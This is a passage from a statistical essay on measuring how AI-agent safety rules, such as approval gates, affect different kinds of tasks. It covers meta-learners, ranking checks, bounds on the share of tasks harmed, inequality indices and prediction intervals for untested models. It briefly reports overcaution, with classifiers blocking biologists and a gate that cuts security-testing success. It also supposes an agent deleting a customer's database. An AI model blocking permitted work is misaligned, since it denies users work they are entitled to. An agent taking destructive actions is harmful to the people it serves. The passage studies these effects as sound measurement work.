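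*Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (2017) introduced the X-learner, which is useful when one rule has much more data than the other, as in the first stage of a rollout. It begins with the same two models. For each task under the new rule, it subtracts the predicted result under the old rule from the actual result. For each task under the old rule, it subtracts the actual result from the predicted result under the new rule. It then trains one model on each rule's tasks to predict these differences from the features, and takes a weighted average of the two models' predictions. If few tasks got the new rule, most of the weight goes to the model trained on those tasks, because their differences were calculated using predictions from the old rule's model, which was trained on much more data.

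The R-learner first removes the part of each result that the task's difficulty explains. Let T be 1 if the task got the new rule and 0 if it got the old one, p(x) the probability of getting the new rule, and m(x) the predicted success rate without knowing which rule applied. The R-learner looks for the function τ(x) that makes the average of this expression as small as possible:

[(Y − m(x)) − (T − p(x)) × τ(x)]²

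A success on a task with a predicted success rate of 40% counts as +0.6, while a success on a task with a rate of 95% counts as +0.05. This keeps the rule from looking beneficial just because more easy tasks happened to be run under it. *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2017) shows that mild errors in m(x) and p(x) have little effect on the result.

### The doubly robust score

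The doubly robust learner, or DR-learner, gives every task a score that equals the rule's effect on average. Let μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) be the predicted success rates under the new and old rules. The score is

φ = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) + T × [Y − μ₁(x)] / p(x) − (1 − T) × [Y − μ₀(x)] / [1 − p(x)]

The first two terms are the T-learner's estimate. The other terms correct that estimate using the difference between the actual and predicted results. Dividing by the probability of assignment makes each task also represent similar tasks that got the other rule.

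For example, suppose the models predict that a kind of task succeeds 80% of the time under the old rule and 70% under the new one. The prediction for the old rule is right, but the true rate under the new rule is 50%. If tasks are split evenly between the rules, a success under the new rule scores −0.1 + 0.3/0.5 = +0.5 and a failure scores −0.1 − 0.7/0.5 = −1.5, for an average of −0.5. Tasks under the old rule average −0.1, because the model for that rule is right on average. The mean over all tasks is −0.3, which matches the true effect of −30 points, even though the models predicted −10 points.

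The score is also right on average if the success predictions are right but the assignment probabilities are wrong, because the misses then average out to zero whatever they are divided by. If both are wrong, Kennedy shows that the extra squared error is at most proportional to the product of their squared errors. Errors of 10 and 20 percentage points would then add an error on the order of 2 points. In a randomised test, the operator knows the assignment probabilities, so the scores are right on average however bad the success predictions are, and better predictions only reduce the noise.

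The operator estimates effects by training a model to predict the scores from the features. The models that supply μ₁ and μ₀ must be trained on other tasks, because otherwise they may already be fitted to the results they are supposed to correct. The operator can then swap the sets of tasks and average the predicted effects, so that all the data are used.

In Kennedy's simulations, where the treatment never had an effect, the DR-learner had smaller errors than the T-learner. The X-learner fell between them on the simpler problem. But the DR-learner's scores become very noisy when few tasks get one of the rules. If only 2% of tasks get the new rule and one of them fails despite a predicted success rate of 70%, the correction to its score is −0.7/0.02, or −35. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) recommends the R-learner when the effect follows a simple pattern, because it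 avoids dividing by small probabilities.

### Sorting held-out tasks by predicted effect

An operator can usually check a weather forecast against the weather, but not a predicted effect against the true one, because each task in a live test has only one outcome. The generic method of Chernozhukov and colleagues checks averages instead. It works with any prediction model and doesn't assume that the model is any good:

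1. Divide the tasks at random into two halves and train the model on one half.
2. Use the model to predict the effect on each task in the other half, and sort these tasks into five equal groups, from most harmed to most helped.
3. Measure the actual effect in each group by comparing the two rules.
4. Compare the features of the most and least affected groups.

The next table shows what this would give for the invented fleet if the model ranked every task correctly.

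| Fifth of held-out tasks | Kinds of task | True effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Most harmed | All security testing and data analysis, some customer service | −8.5 |
| Second | Customer service | 0 |
| Third to fifth | Coding | +2 |

After a full day's test, each fifth of the held-out half would contain about 500 tasks under each rule. The effects in the first and last fifths would differ by 10.5 points, nearly three times the standard error of that difference, which is good evidence that the ranking reflects real differences in the effect. If the model had only learned noise, the five effects would be about the same.

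Even this perfect ranking understates the harm to security tests, because the most harmed fifth also includes work that loses little or nothing. Comparing features could also mislead, because half the tasks in that fifth are data analysis, which loses only 2 points, and only a quarter are security tests. Looking at the most harmed twentieth would solve both problems here, but it would be less precise because it has a quarter as many tasks.

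The result from a single random division can depend on chance, and an analyst may be tempted to try several divisions and keep the most convincing result. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure over many random divisions. They report the median effects and median p-values, and adjust the significance level for the variation between divisions.

### Measuring how well a ranking works

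Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, avoid having to choose between fifths and twentieths. Rank the tasks from most to least harmed, and for any share *u* at the top of the ranking calculate

TOC(u) = average loss among the top u − average loss among all tasks

In the invented fleet, the average loss is 0.5 points. With a perfect ranking, TOC is 29.5 points for the top 5% of tasks, 8 points for the top 20% and zero for the whole fleet.

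Two common one-number summaries of this curve are AUTOC, which is the area under it, and the Qini coefficient, which multiplies each value of TOC by *u* before taking the area and so gives less weight to small groups at the top. In the invented fleet, the most harmed twentieth of tasks contributes 27% of AUTOC but less than 4% of the Qini coefficient. Yadlowsky and colleagues found in simulations that AUTOC is better at detecting an effect confined to a few people and Qini is better when many are affected, so AUTOC is the better choice for finding a small group that a rule severely harms.

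A ranking unrelated to the effect has an expected score of zero on both measures. Both also work for any ranking, whatever method produced it, so an operator could use them to compare a causal forest with a simpler ranking that orders kinds of task by how often the rule would stop them in a silent run. If the forest doesn't do better on held-out tasks, there is little reason to use it.

Yadlowsky and colleagues tried this on two trials of intensive treatment for high blood pressure, with about 9,000 and 4,500 patients. They ranked the patients in each trial by five methods, including a causal forest trained on the other trial and standard scores for the risk of heart disease. None of the rankings did significantly better than chance in either trial. Earlier papers had reported differences between patients in these trials, but Yadlowsky and colleagues corresponded with the researchers who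 wrote them and identified problems that would tend to invalidate some of the findings. The trials may also have been too small to detect real differences.

They had more success with online advertising, where they trained the rankings on 320,000 records and tested them on another 320,000. Ranking people by predicted effect and ranking them by how likely they were to visit the website anyway both clearly beat chance. For website visits, ranking by predicted effect had a 25% higher AUTOC, but its advantage disappeared beyond the top 10% of people, and the Qini coefficients were about the same.

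### Predictions that disagree with the experiment

A model can rank tasks well and still be wrong about the size of the effect in a particular group. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Persson, Bakker and colleagues, February 2026) examines what happens when a company averages a model's predicted effects over a group such as a country. The average can differ from the group's real effect even if the model's errors cancel out over the whole population. This is because training fits the model to all the data together, and the usual protections against overfitting pull unusual effects towards the overall average. Small groups tend to be affected most, much as security testing was when shrinkage was applied to the small test.

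Their test compares the average predicted effect in a group with the effect measured in a randomised experiment. If the two differ significantly, the test classifies the predictions for that group as biased.

The obvious correction is to subtract B from every prediction in the group. But B is noisy in small groups, so Persson and colleagues subtract only γB, where

γ = b² / (b² + σ²)

Here b is the true bias and σ is the standard error of B, and both have to be estimated. Suppose a model predicts an average loss of 8 points in security testing, but the loss on 250 held-out security tests is 30 points, with a standard error of 5.7. Then B is 22 points, almost four standard errors, and γ is about 0.94. The corrected prediction is a loss of about 29 points.

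Persson and colleagues applied the method to an experiment at the travel company Booking.com, with 18.5 million sessions in each arm. The experiment offered some users a free benefit if they booked a hotel. An existing model, trained on a similar experiment a year earlier, predicted the offer's effect from eight features of each user's past behaviour. The researchers compared its predictions with the measured effects by country.

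The predicted effects varied much less between countries than the measured ones. For the smallest countries, the errors ranged from about −2 to more than +4 standard deviations of the measured country effects. For the five largest, which supplied over three quarters of the data, the errors stayed within 1 standard deviation. Every version of the correction reduced the largest positive error from over 4 to just above 1, but subtracting all of B made the largest negative error worse by nearly one standard deviation. The version based on γ gave the closest match overall. The researchers measured these results on data they had not used to calculate B. On the original data, subtracting all of B would have appeared to remove the error completely for every country.

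The correction moves every prediction in a group by the same amount, so it doesn't help identify which tasks within the group are worst affected. It can also make decisions about individuals worse. When Persson and colleagues used advertising data to simulate choosing who sees an ad, subtracting all of B reduced profits the most.

### Which features of an agent's task to use

These studies dealt with patients, advertising and hotel bookings, so applying their methods to agents is an inference. The main new difficulty is that agents leave detailed records of everything they do, and most of that information can't be used to form groups. Athey and Imbens require features that the treatment cannot affect, the same condition that applies to groups chosen in advance. For agents, usable features include the text of the original request, the model, its tools and permissions, and the failure rate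 on similar tasks before the test. The number of steps and the amount of text processed are unusable because the rule change can affect them. The same is true of the user's later messages, which may be reactions to a block.

A search that uses the wrong feature can give badly misleading results. In one example, agents attempt 500 short tasks and 500 long ones under each rule. Under the old rule, they complete 80% of each kind. The new rule stops 100 of the long tasks after a few steps, and these fail.

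| Grouping | Successes, old rule | Successes, new rule | Apparent effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 400 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 0 |
| Long tasks | 400 of 500 | 320 of 500 | −16 |
| Runs with few steps | 400 of 500 | 400 of 600 | −13 |
| Runs with many steps | 400 of 500 | 320 of 400 | 0 |

The first two rows group tasks by how long they would normally take, which an operator could predict from the request, and correctly show that the rule hurts long tasks. The last two rows group tasks by how many steps the agent actually took, and wrongly suggest that the rule hurts short tasks. A causal forest would produce the same error if its features included the number of steps taken, and held-out data would not reveal the error because it would appear there too.

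An operator can train a model on logs from before the test to predict, from each request, how many steps it will take or how likely the rule is to stop it. Those predictions are fixed before the rule acts, so they are safe to use as features.

Replay makes the search simpler. When every task has runs under both rules, the operator already has an estimated effect Dᵢ for each task and can train an ordinary prediction model on these differences, without a T-, X- or R-learner. The operator still needs to hold out half the data for testing. All runs of the same task have to go into the same half, and near-identical tasks from one user or project should also stay together. Otherwise, the model can learn the quirks of a task in one half and appear to predict them in the other.

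### Grouping tasks with a language model

The request is often the most informative feature, but a causal tree can't split on free text. One solution is to have a language model turn each request into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then use a clustering program to group requests with similar embeddings. Another is to have a language model propose categories from a sample of requests and then assign every request to one of them. Either method could put Patro's request in a group for biology software.

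Both methods require the analyst to decide which model to use, how to word its instructions, how many groups to make and what to call them. An analyst who tries ten versions with 20 groups each has examined 200 groups. If the rule has the same effect everywhere, about ten of the 200 will still differ significantly from the average at the 5% level. The analyst may report only the version with the clearest result, perhaps without thinking of the other nine as tests.

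The names that the model gives groups can also mislead. A group called "medical research" might consist mostly of requests to format references, so people should read a sample from each group before drawing conclusions from its name.

The safest approach is to create the groups from requests that arrived before the test, without looking at any outcomes, and then leave them unchanged. The language model that assigns new tasks to these groups should see only the request, not the rule or the result. Persson and colleagues allow such groups in their own test, provided that the groups come from information available before treatment and don't depend on the test itself. An operator who wants to try several groupings should compare them only in the search half, then test only the chosen one on the held-out half. If that grouping contains many groups, the p-values still need a correction such as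 false discovery control.

### Thousands of tasks, but only six models

Searches of this kind need a lot of data. Detecting a 10-point loss in a group requires 256 of its tasks under each rule, according to the formula for group sizes in the previous section. If the affected group makes up 1% of the work, the held-out half needs about 51,000 tasks to include enough from that group, and the search half needs at least as many. The invented fleet would take about ten days to supply both halves.

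*On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning* (2022) proves that shallow causal trees can remain wrong for some combinations of features however much data they have, even with honest estimation. The results for broad groups of held-out tasks are therefore more trustworthy than the predicted effect on any single task.

Models are different because a fleet may use only a handful of them. In the GAP benchmark, the safety paragraph improved GPT-5.2, GLM and Kimi more than Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. An analyst who looks for a feature that explains this, such as model size or training method, may find one by chance. Suppose the analyst checks 20 yes/no features unrelated to the effect, each as likely to be true as false of any model. There is a 47% chance that at least one of them exactly separates the three models that improved more from the three that improved less.

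More runs would measure each model's gain more precisely, but there would still be only six gains to explain. Holding out three models would leave three to search and three to check, which is too few for either. With so few models, an operator can measure the effect on each one separately and search for affected groups only among the tasks.

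## Measuring whether the harm is concentrated

Even after estimating the effects on dozens of kinds of task, an operator may not know whether a small average loss includes large losses for a minority. Several summary measures address this question by counting harmed tasks, averaging the largest losses, comparing users with one another, or looking only at the worst-affected group.

### The share of tasks harmed

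The most direct measure is the share of tasks that would succeed under the old rule but fail under the new one. An ordinary experiment can't determine this share because it doesn't show which outcomes belong to the same individual, as *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains.

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a website test in which the click rate is 50% for both versions. The new version may have affected nobody, or it may have lost every user who would have clicked on the old one and won over every user who wouldn't have.

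The success rates do set limits, however. If p₀ is the success rate under the old rule and p₁ the rate under the new one, then

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

The lower limit holds because a success rate can't fall by 10 points unless at least 10% of tasks go from success to failure. The upper limit holds because a harmed task succeeds under the old rule and fails under the new one, so there can't be more harmed tasks than old successes or new failures. Kallus proves that every value between the limits fits the data equally well, so a larger test would not narrow the range.

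In the invented fleet, p₀ is 0.8 and p₁ is 0.795. The lower limit is 0.8 − 0.795 = 0.005, and the upper limit is the smaller of 0.8 and 0.205. The gate therefore harms between 0.5% and 20.5% of tasks, or between 50 and 2,050 a day. The operator can also calculate the limits for each group and add them up:

| Group | Tasks a day | p₀ | p₁ | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6,000 | 80% | 82% | 0 | 1,080 |
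| Customer service | 2,500 | 80% | 80% | 0 | 500 |
| Data analysis | 1,000 | 80% | 78% | 20 | 220 |
| Security testing | 500 | 80% | 50% | 150 | 250 |
| Sum of the groups | 10,000 | | | 170 (1.7%) | 2,050 (20.5%) |

The lower limit rises from 0.5% to 1.7% because coding's gain of 120 tasks no longer cancels losses in other groups. The upper limit stays the same because in every group it equals the failure rate under the new rule, and the groups' failures add up to the fleet's failures.

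Grouping lowers the upper limit only if it separates tasks that usually succeed from tasks that usually fail. More exactly, p₀ + p₁ has to be above 1 in some groups and below 1 in others (Liang and Wu, 2025, *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*). Suppose the operator can divide the coding tasks into 4,800 easy ones, with success rates of 96% under the old rule and 97% under the new one, and 1,200 hard ones, with rates of 16% and 22%. At most 144 easy tasks can be harmed, because only 3% fail under the new rule. At most 192 hard tasks can be harmed, because only 16% succeeded under the old one. The limit for coding falls from 1,080 to 336 tasks, and the limit for the fleet falls from 20.5% to 13.1%.

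Liang and Wu prove that four groups are always enough to get the narrowest range that the available features allow. A task's group depends on which of four results is most predictable for it: success or failure under the old rule, or success or failure under the new rule.

This method was applied to a trial of HIV treatments that measured whether a patient's count of CD4 immune cells had risen after about 20 weeks. A combination of two drugs raised the share of patients who improved by about 12 percentage points compared with one drug alone. If nothing else was known about the patients, the combination could have harmed between 0% and 43.6% of them. Grouping the patients by their predicted outcomes narrowed this range to between 0.4% and 31.8%. Allowing for sampling error returned the lower limit to zero, so the trial gave no firm evidence that the combination harmed anyone.

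Sampling error can also make the lower limit too high, because the formula counts apparent losses and ignores apparent gains. Suppose a rule has no effect on any of 20 equal groups, and each group's estimated effect has a standard error of 5 points. On average, the formula would then give a lower limit of 2% of tasks harmed.

Kallus's method for estimating the limits reduces such errors. It uses one part of the data to predict which kinds of people lose from the change, and another part to measure the net loss among them. If the predictions are wrong, the measured group leaves out some losers or includes some winners, and its net loss is smaller than it should be. The lower limit is then too low, but still valid. Similarly, errors in the predictions used for the upper limit can only make it too high. These guarantees hold in large samples if the analyst knows how the treatment was assigned,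 as in a randomised test.

Kallus applied the method to an experiment with unemployed people in France. Some received only standard benefits, some could also get counselling from a public agency, and others could get it from private firms. Changing from private to public counselling slightly raised the share who found work within six months. Without information about the participants, the results were consistent with the change harming nobody. With that information, the lower limit on the share harmed and its confidence interval were above zero, so the change must have kept some people from finding work in that time. The same was true of offering either kind of counselling instead of standard benefits alone.

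The method can't identify which individuals the change harmed. Kallus suggests starting with the kinds of people whose predicted effect is negative.

For agents, the share harmed also includes tasks that flip by chance, which an operator can separate from real harm only by rerunning tasks.

### The average loss among the worst-affected tasks

Counting harmed tasks doesn't show how badly they are harmed, which matters when the outcome is a score, a delay or a user's success rate over many tasks. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. CVaR is the average effect among the fraction α of individuals with the worst effects, such as the worst-affected tenth when α = 10%.

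Since nobody observes individual effects in an ordinary test, the natural substitute is to rank tasks by the average effect on tasks of their kind. If τᵢ is the effect on task i and τ(x) is the average effect on tasks with features x, Kallus proves that

CVaR(τᵢ) ≤ CVaR(τ(x))

The true average effect on the worst-affected tasks is at least as bad as the estimated one, because an average effect for one kind of task can combine large losses with gains or no change. The two are equal only when grouping tasks by their features identifies the worst-affected ones perfectly.

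The invented fleet shows how large the gap can be. When each task simply succeeds or fails, the tail average depends only on α, the average effect τ and the share harmed, h:

CVaR = max{−1, −h/α, 1 + (τ − 1)/α}

This corrects a misprint in Kallus's version of the last term. The table uses 1.7% and 20.5% as the limits for the share harmed.

| Worst-affected share of tasks | Average loss estimated from group effects (points) | Smallest possible true loss (points) | Largest possible true loss (points) |
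|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | 30 | 34 | 100 |
| 20% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 100 |
| All tasks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When tasks are ranked by group, the worst-affected 5% are the 500 security tests, which lose 30 points on average. But at least 170 tasks across the fleet go from success to failure. When tasks are ranked individually, the worst-affected 500 include all of these, so they lose an average of at least 170/500, or 34 points. The worst-affected 100 tasks all fail because of the rule. With pass/fail outcomes, the average loss among the worst-affected tasks therefore adds no information beyond the average effect and the share harmed. It is more useful for numerical outcomes.

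In the French experiment, changing from private to public counselling raised the share of people who found work by 1.22 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.35 to 2.8. Kallus nevertheless found, with 90% confidence, that the average effect was negative in a group that made up 56% of the participants. This doesn't mean that the change harmed 56% of participants, because many people in the group would have had the same outcome either way. If the average effect really was 1.22 points, the change can't have harmed more than 49.4% of all participants.

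The result depended on which features were available. When the analysis used only age, leaving school early, African nationality and living in the Paris region, it found no significant harm. So if an operator finds no harmed tail using a few broad features, there may still be one.

To find out how much worse the true tail could be, Kallus sets limits on how much individual effects vary among people with the same features. If v₀ and v₁ are the variances of the outcome under the two treatments among such people, the variance of their individual effects is

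v₀ + v₁ − 2ρ√(v₀v₁)

where ρ is the correlation between a person's two outcomes. No ordinary experiment can measure ρ. Setting it to −1 allows for the most variation and gives a limit that is always valid. In the French data, setting it to 1 gave almost the same tail average as the estimate based on features.

### Why comparing the bottom tenths is not enough

A simpler approach is to compare the success rate of the worst-off tenth of users under each rule. But the rule change could hurt some users badly even if this rate stays the same, because the two tenths may contain different people.

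Suppose five users have these success rates under the two rules:

| User | Old rule | New rule | Individual effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 55% | −35 |
| B | 80% | 95% | +15 |
| C | 70% | 85% | +15 |
| D | 60% | 75% | +15 |
| E | 50% | 65% | +15 |

The lowest rate rises from 50% to 55%, the middle one from 70% to 75% and the highest from 90% to 95%, yet user A's rate falls by 35 points. In a test that assigns each user to one rule, the operator would see only the two sets of rates and could easily miss this drop.

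A quantile is the value at a given position in a ranking, such as the median. The difference between two quantiles compares outcomes at the same position under two rules, while a quantile of the differences describes the effects on individuals. Athey and Imbens make this distinction in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) and note that the data do not in general determine the quantiles of individual effects. The two measures agree when switching rules changes everyone's outcome by the same amount.

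A randomised test can still put limits on the quantiles of individual effects. Du and Li (2026), in *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects*, developed a method that relies only on the random assignment. To test whether at most 20 users under the new rule lost more than 10 points, for example, an analyst would do the following:

1. Take the 20 users with the worst results under the new rule, and assume that they would have had the best results of all under the old one.
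2. Add 10 points to the result of every other user under the new rule.
3. Compare these adjusted results with the actual results under the old rule, using the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

These assumptions are as favourable as possible to the claim. If the adjusted results still look worse than chance could explain, more than 20 users must have lost over 10 points. Repeating the test with other numbers gives limits for every quantile at once. Du and Li show that, under certain conditions and with a large enough test, these limits become as tight as the two distributions allow.

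### Inequality between users

Economists have long used indices to measure how unequally a country distributes its income. In *Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020), LinkedIn applied one of them, the Atkinson index, to its A/B tests. For n users with outcomes x₁ to xₙ, such as visits to the website, it is

A = 1 − [(1/n) Σ xᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) / mean(x)

The index is 0 if everyone has the same outcome, and it increases with inequality. The number ε (which can't be 1 in this formula) represents how much the decision maker dislikes inequality. An index of 0.01 means the decision maker would give up 1% of the total to make everyone's share equal.

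LinkedIn chose ε by asking people to imagine a website with a million visits a week, where half the users make 95% of the visits. A redesign would reduce that half's share to 70% but also reduce the total. The lowest total a person would accept determines ε. By the formula, a minimum of 900,000 visits gives an ε of about 0.2, and a minimum of about 476,000 gives an ε close to 1.

The choice of ε can determine whether the index reflects concentrated harm at all. Suppose the invented fleet has 20 agents that each do 500 tasks a day, and one agent does all the security testing. Under the old rule, all the agents have the same success rate, so the index is 0. Under the new rule, the index is only 0.002 with an ε of 0.5, equivalent to about 18 completed tasks a day. With an ε of 5, it is 0.045, equivalent to about 360 tasks.

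An operator has to calculate the index from each user's or agent's success rate. Single tasks count as 0 or 1, and raising those values to a power below 1 leaves them unchanged, so an index calculated from single tasks depends only on the overall success rate.

For each experiment, LinkedIn calculates the index separately for users with the new version and users with the old one, then tests whether the difference is statistically significant. It also estimates the effect on the whole website, including users outside the experiment, and this can reverse the conclusion. For example, if a feature helps moderately active users and the experiment leaves out the least active ones, inequality falls among the participants but may rise across the website.

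Every month, staff meet the teams whose experiments most increased or reduced inequality. After more than a year and thousands of experiments, Saint-Jacques and colleagues reported that changes with no average effect often still affected some users. For instance, LinkedIn cancelled a plan to promote one feature because it made engagement more unequal, even though average engagement with other parts of the site had not fallen. Faster pages and an app for slow connections reduced inequality because they mostly helped the least active users. The teams often had not intended these effects.

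The Atkinson index measures inequality in outcomes rather than the rule's effect on each user, so it can't detect users swapping outcomes. For the five users above, with an ε of 0.5, the index falls from 0.010 to 0.009 and the average outcome rises, so the new rule looks better on both measures even though user A loses 35 points. The index tends to fall when a rule harms the agents that used to do best. An operator who mainly worries about agents that already struggle may accept this, but the index is a poor way to detect serious harm to a previously successful agent.

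### The worst group

Many operators will look at the group with the largest estimated loss. This is easy to understand and often identifies the problem, as with the biologists whom Fable 5's classifiers blocked. But the largest estimate is usually due partly to chance, so it tends to overstate that group's loss.

The table shows how quickly this error grows when the operator splits the same data into more groups. It assumes a rule with no effect, a success rate of 80% and 5,000 tasks under each rule.

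| Number of equal groups | Tasks in each group, under each rule | Standard error of each effect (points) | Average apparent loss in the worst group (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,250 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 250 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 8.0 | 20 |

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in studies of whether AI models work equally well for different groups of people. Noise inflated every common summary they examined, including the gap between the best and worst groups and the largest distance from the average. A model's performance could therefore look more unequal across languages than across age groups just because there are more languages.

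The variance between groups is the easiest of these summaries to correct. On average, the variance of the estimates equals the true variance plus the mean of the squared standard errors, so

corrected variance = variance of the estimates − mean squared standard error

In the row with 20 groups, the estimated effects would have a variance of about 12.8, all of it due to noise. Subtracting the mean squared standard error, also 12.8, leaves zero.

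The bootstrap, a common way to get a confidence interval, resamples the data many times, and each new sample adds noise. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with no real differences between them, and the usual 95% bootstrap interval never contained the true variance of zero, even with the correction above. When they also corrected for the noise from resampling, the interval contained zero more than 99% of the time.

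The extra correction changed the conclusion when Lum and colleagues applied it to a model they had trained on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. In the uncorrected analysis, the share of high earners the model identified differed clearly by race and by age. After the full correction, the data were also compatible with no difference.

To correct the estimate of the worst group's effect, an operator can measure it again on held-out tasks. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives a method that uses all the data and adapts to how much the selection matters. After a full day's test in the invented fleet, security testing would show a loss of about 30 points and the next-worst group a loss of about 2, a gap of almost six standard errors. Chance is very unlikely to have determined which group came last, so the estimate needs little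 correction. In the earlier test on a tenth of the traffic, the gap between the two worst groups was only about one standard error.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) also finds that the best method depends on how close the groups' true results are. When they are similar, splitting the data reduces bias most, and a bootstrap correction gives the smallest overall error. When they are far apart, the plain estimate does best. The correction in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) removes most of the bias that remains after a search for subgroups, but what is left can be about as large as a standard error.

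### Rare but severe harm

All the measures so far need enough events to estimate a rate, but a rule change might cause a disaster too rare to appear in most tests. For example, an agent might delete a customer's database because the approval it needed to make a backup came too late.

If the true rate is p and tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no events in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

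p = 3/n

This is the *rule of three*, and it gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. After 600 tasks without a disaster, rates up to about 0.5% remain plausible, because that rate would still produce 600 disaster-free tasks about one time in 20. In the invented fleet, it would mean 50 disasters a day.

Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that did not occur in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. If security tests make up 5% of the 600 tasks, there are only 30, and the limit for that group is about 10%. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, an operator would need 300,000 clean tasks. This would take the whole fleet 30 days under the new safety rule, but security testing alone would take 600 days.

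The limit is higher still when an operator checks many groups and then makes claims about the clean ones. With 20 groups of 600 tasks each, the operator needs a limit of about 6/n, or 1%, to have 95% confidence in all the claims together. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) discusses a similar application, in which engineers monitor many components that have never failed.

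Finding no harm is also weak evidence if the test was unlikely to detect it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of medical trials to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If an agent's damage appears a week later, a one-day test will miss it, however many tasks the test includes.

Comparing two rules is even harder. If neither causes a disaster in 600 tasks, the new rule may have eliminated a risk of almost 0.5%, introduced one or changed nothing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a clean test, one that finds no harm, provides little evidence about such differences. Suppose a model is equally likely to have a harm rate of one in 1,000 prompts or one in 2,000. After 520 clean prompts, the size of a widely used safety benchmark, the odds of the higher rate fall only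 from 1 to 0.77. The same test is much more informative about common harms, since 458 clean prompts are enough to favor a rate of 0.5% over 1% by ten to one.

Running more tests of the same kind is an inefficient way to learn about the rarest harms. Kaur recommends tests that an unsafe model would usually fail and a safe one would usually pass. If a test provokes the harm in 90% of attempts on an unsafe model and 10% on a safe one, a single clean attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts would when distinguishing a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. For an approval gate, the operator could delay approval at the most dangerous moments and see what the agents do. Such a test can show whether a disaster is possible, but to estimate how often it would happen, the operator also needs to know how often those moments occur in real work.

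| Measure | Data needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the share of tasks harmed | Success rates under both rules, preferably by group | The exact share, and which tasks are harmed |
| Average effect on the worst-affected share | Reliable effect estimates for detailed kinds of task | Large losses within kinds of task that do well on average |
| Difference between quantiles | Numerical outcomes under each rule | People who change places in the ranking |
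| Limits on the quantiles of individual effects | Numerical outcomes from a randomised test | Who is harmed, and often the exact size of the harm |
| Atkinson index | An outcome for each user or agent, and a choice of ε | Losses among those who used to do best |
| Corrected variance between groups | Group effects and their standard errors | Whether the unusual groups gain or lose |
| Corrected effect in the worst group | Enough tasks in every group, and often a second sample | Harm spread thinly across groups or hidden within them |
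| Rule of three | A count of independent tasks with thorough checks for harm | Any risk below about 3/n |

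## Predicting effects on agents and tasks not yet tested

Fleets gain new models and new kinds of work, so even an operator who has measured a rule's effect on every agent will soon have untested ones. The simplest forecast is that a new agent will respond like the average tested one. The likely error in this forecast depends on how much the tested agents differ from one another.

### From six models to a seventh

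Medical researchers have the same problem when they combine several trials of a treatment and want to know how well it would work somewhere new. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, argued that they should report the whole range of effects as well as the average. Their starting point is the *random-effects model*, which for a rule change is

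measured effect on agent i = m + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here m is the average effect over agents of this kind, uᵢ is the gap between agent i's true effect and m, and eᵢ is sampling error. The model assumes the gaps uᵢ follow a normal distribution with standard deviation t, as in the shrinkage formula.

Two different intervals follow from this model. If SE is the standard error of the estimated average, then

confidence interval for the average = m ± c × SE

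prediction interval for a new agent = m ± c × √(t² + SE²)

The number c comes from Student's t distribution and is about 2.57 for six agents. A *prediction interval* is a range meant to contain the effect on a new agent. It is wider than the confidence interval because it includes the variation between agents.

In the GAP benchmark, the safety paragraph raised the six models' shares of safe runs by 15, 42, 24, 17, 34 and 37 points. The mean gain is 28 points, with a standard deviation of 11.1 points. If the runs are independent, sampling error in each gain is only about 2 points, so nearly all of the spread reflects real differences between models, and t, the standard deviation of the true gains across models, is about 11 points. The standard error of the mean is 11.1/√6, or 4.5 points. This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 16 to 40 points for the average gain, but the 95% prediction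 interval for a seventh model's gain runs from about −3 to 59 points.

Testing more models would soon narrow the confidence interval, but not the prediction interval. The next table holds the mean and standard deviation constant.

| Models tested | Confidence interval for the average gain | Prediction interval for a new model |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 to 40 | −3 to 59 |
| 20 | 23 to 33 | 4 to 52 |
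| 100 | 26 to 30 | 6 to 50 |

*Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* explains that a confidence interval shows only how precisely a study has estimated the mean. People often mistake it for a measure of how much effects vary. Higgins and colleagues illustrated the difference with eight real trials that agreed closely and 80 invented ones whose results varied widely. Both sets had the same average effect and confidence interval.

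Under this statistical model, a seventh AI model has about a 3% chance of becoming less safe with the paragraph and about a 10% chance of gaining less than 10 points.

### When models count as a sample

Higgins and colleagues require the models to be *exchangeable*, which means that before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect a larger effect on one model than on another. They don't require a random sample from a population of models, and these six weren't one. If exchangeability holds, a seventh model's gain is equally likely to take any of the seven places in the ranking. It therefore has a two in seven chance of falling outside the range already seen, below 15 points or above 42, whether or not the effects are normally distributed.

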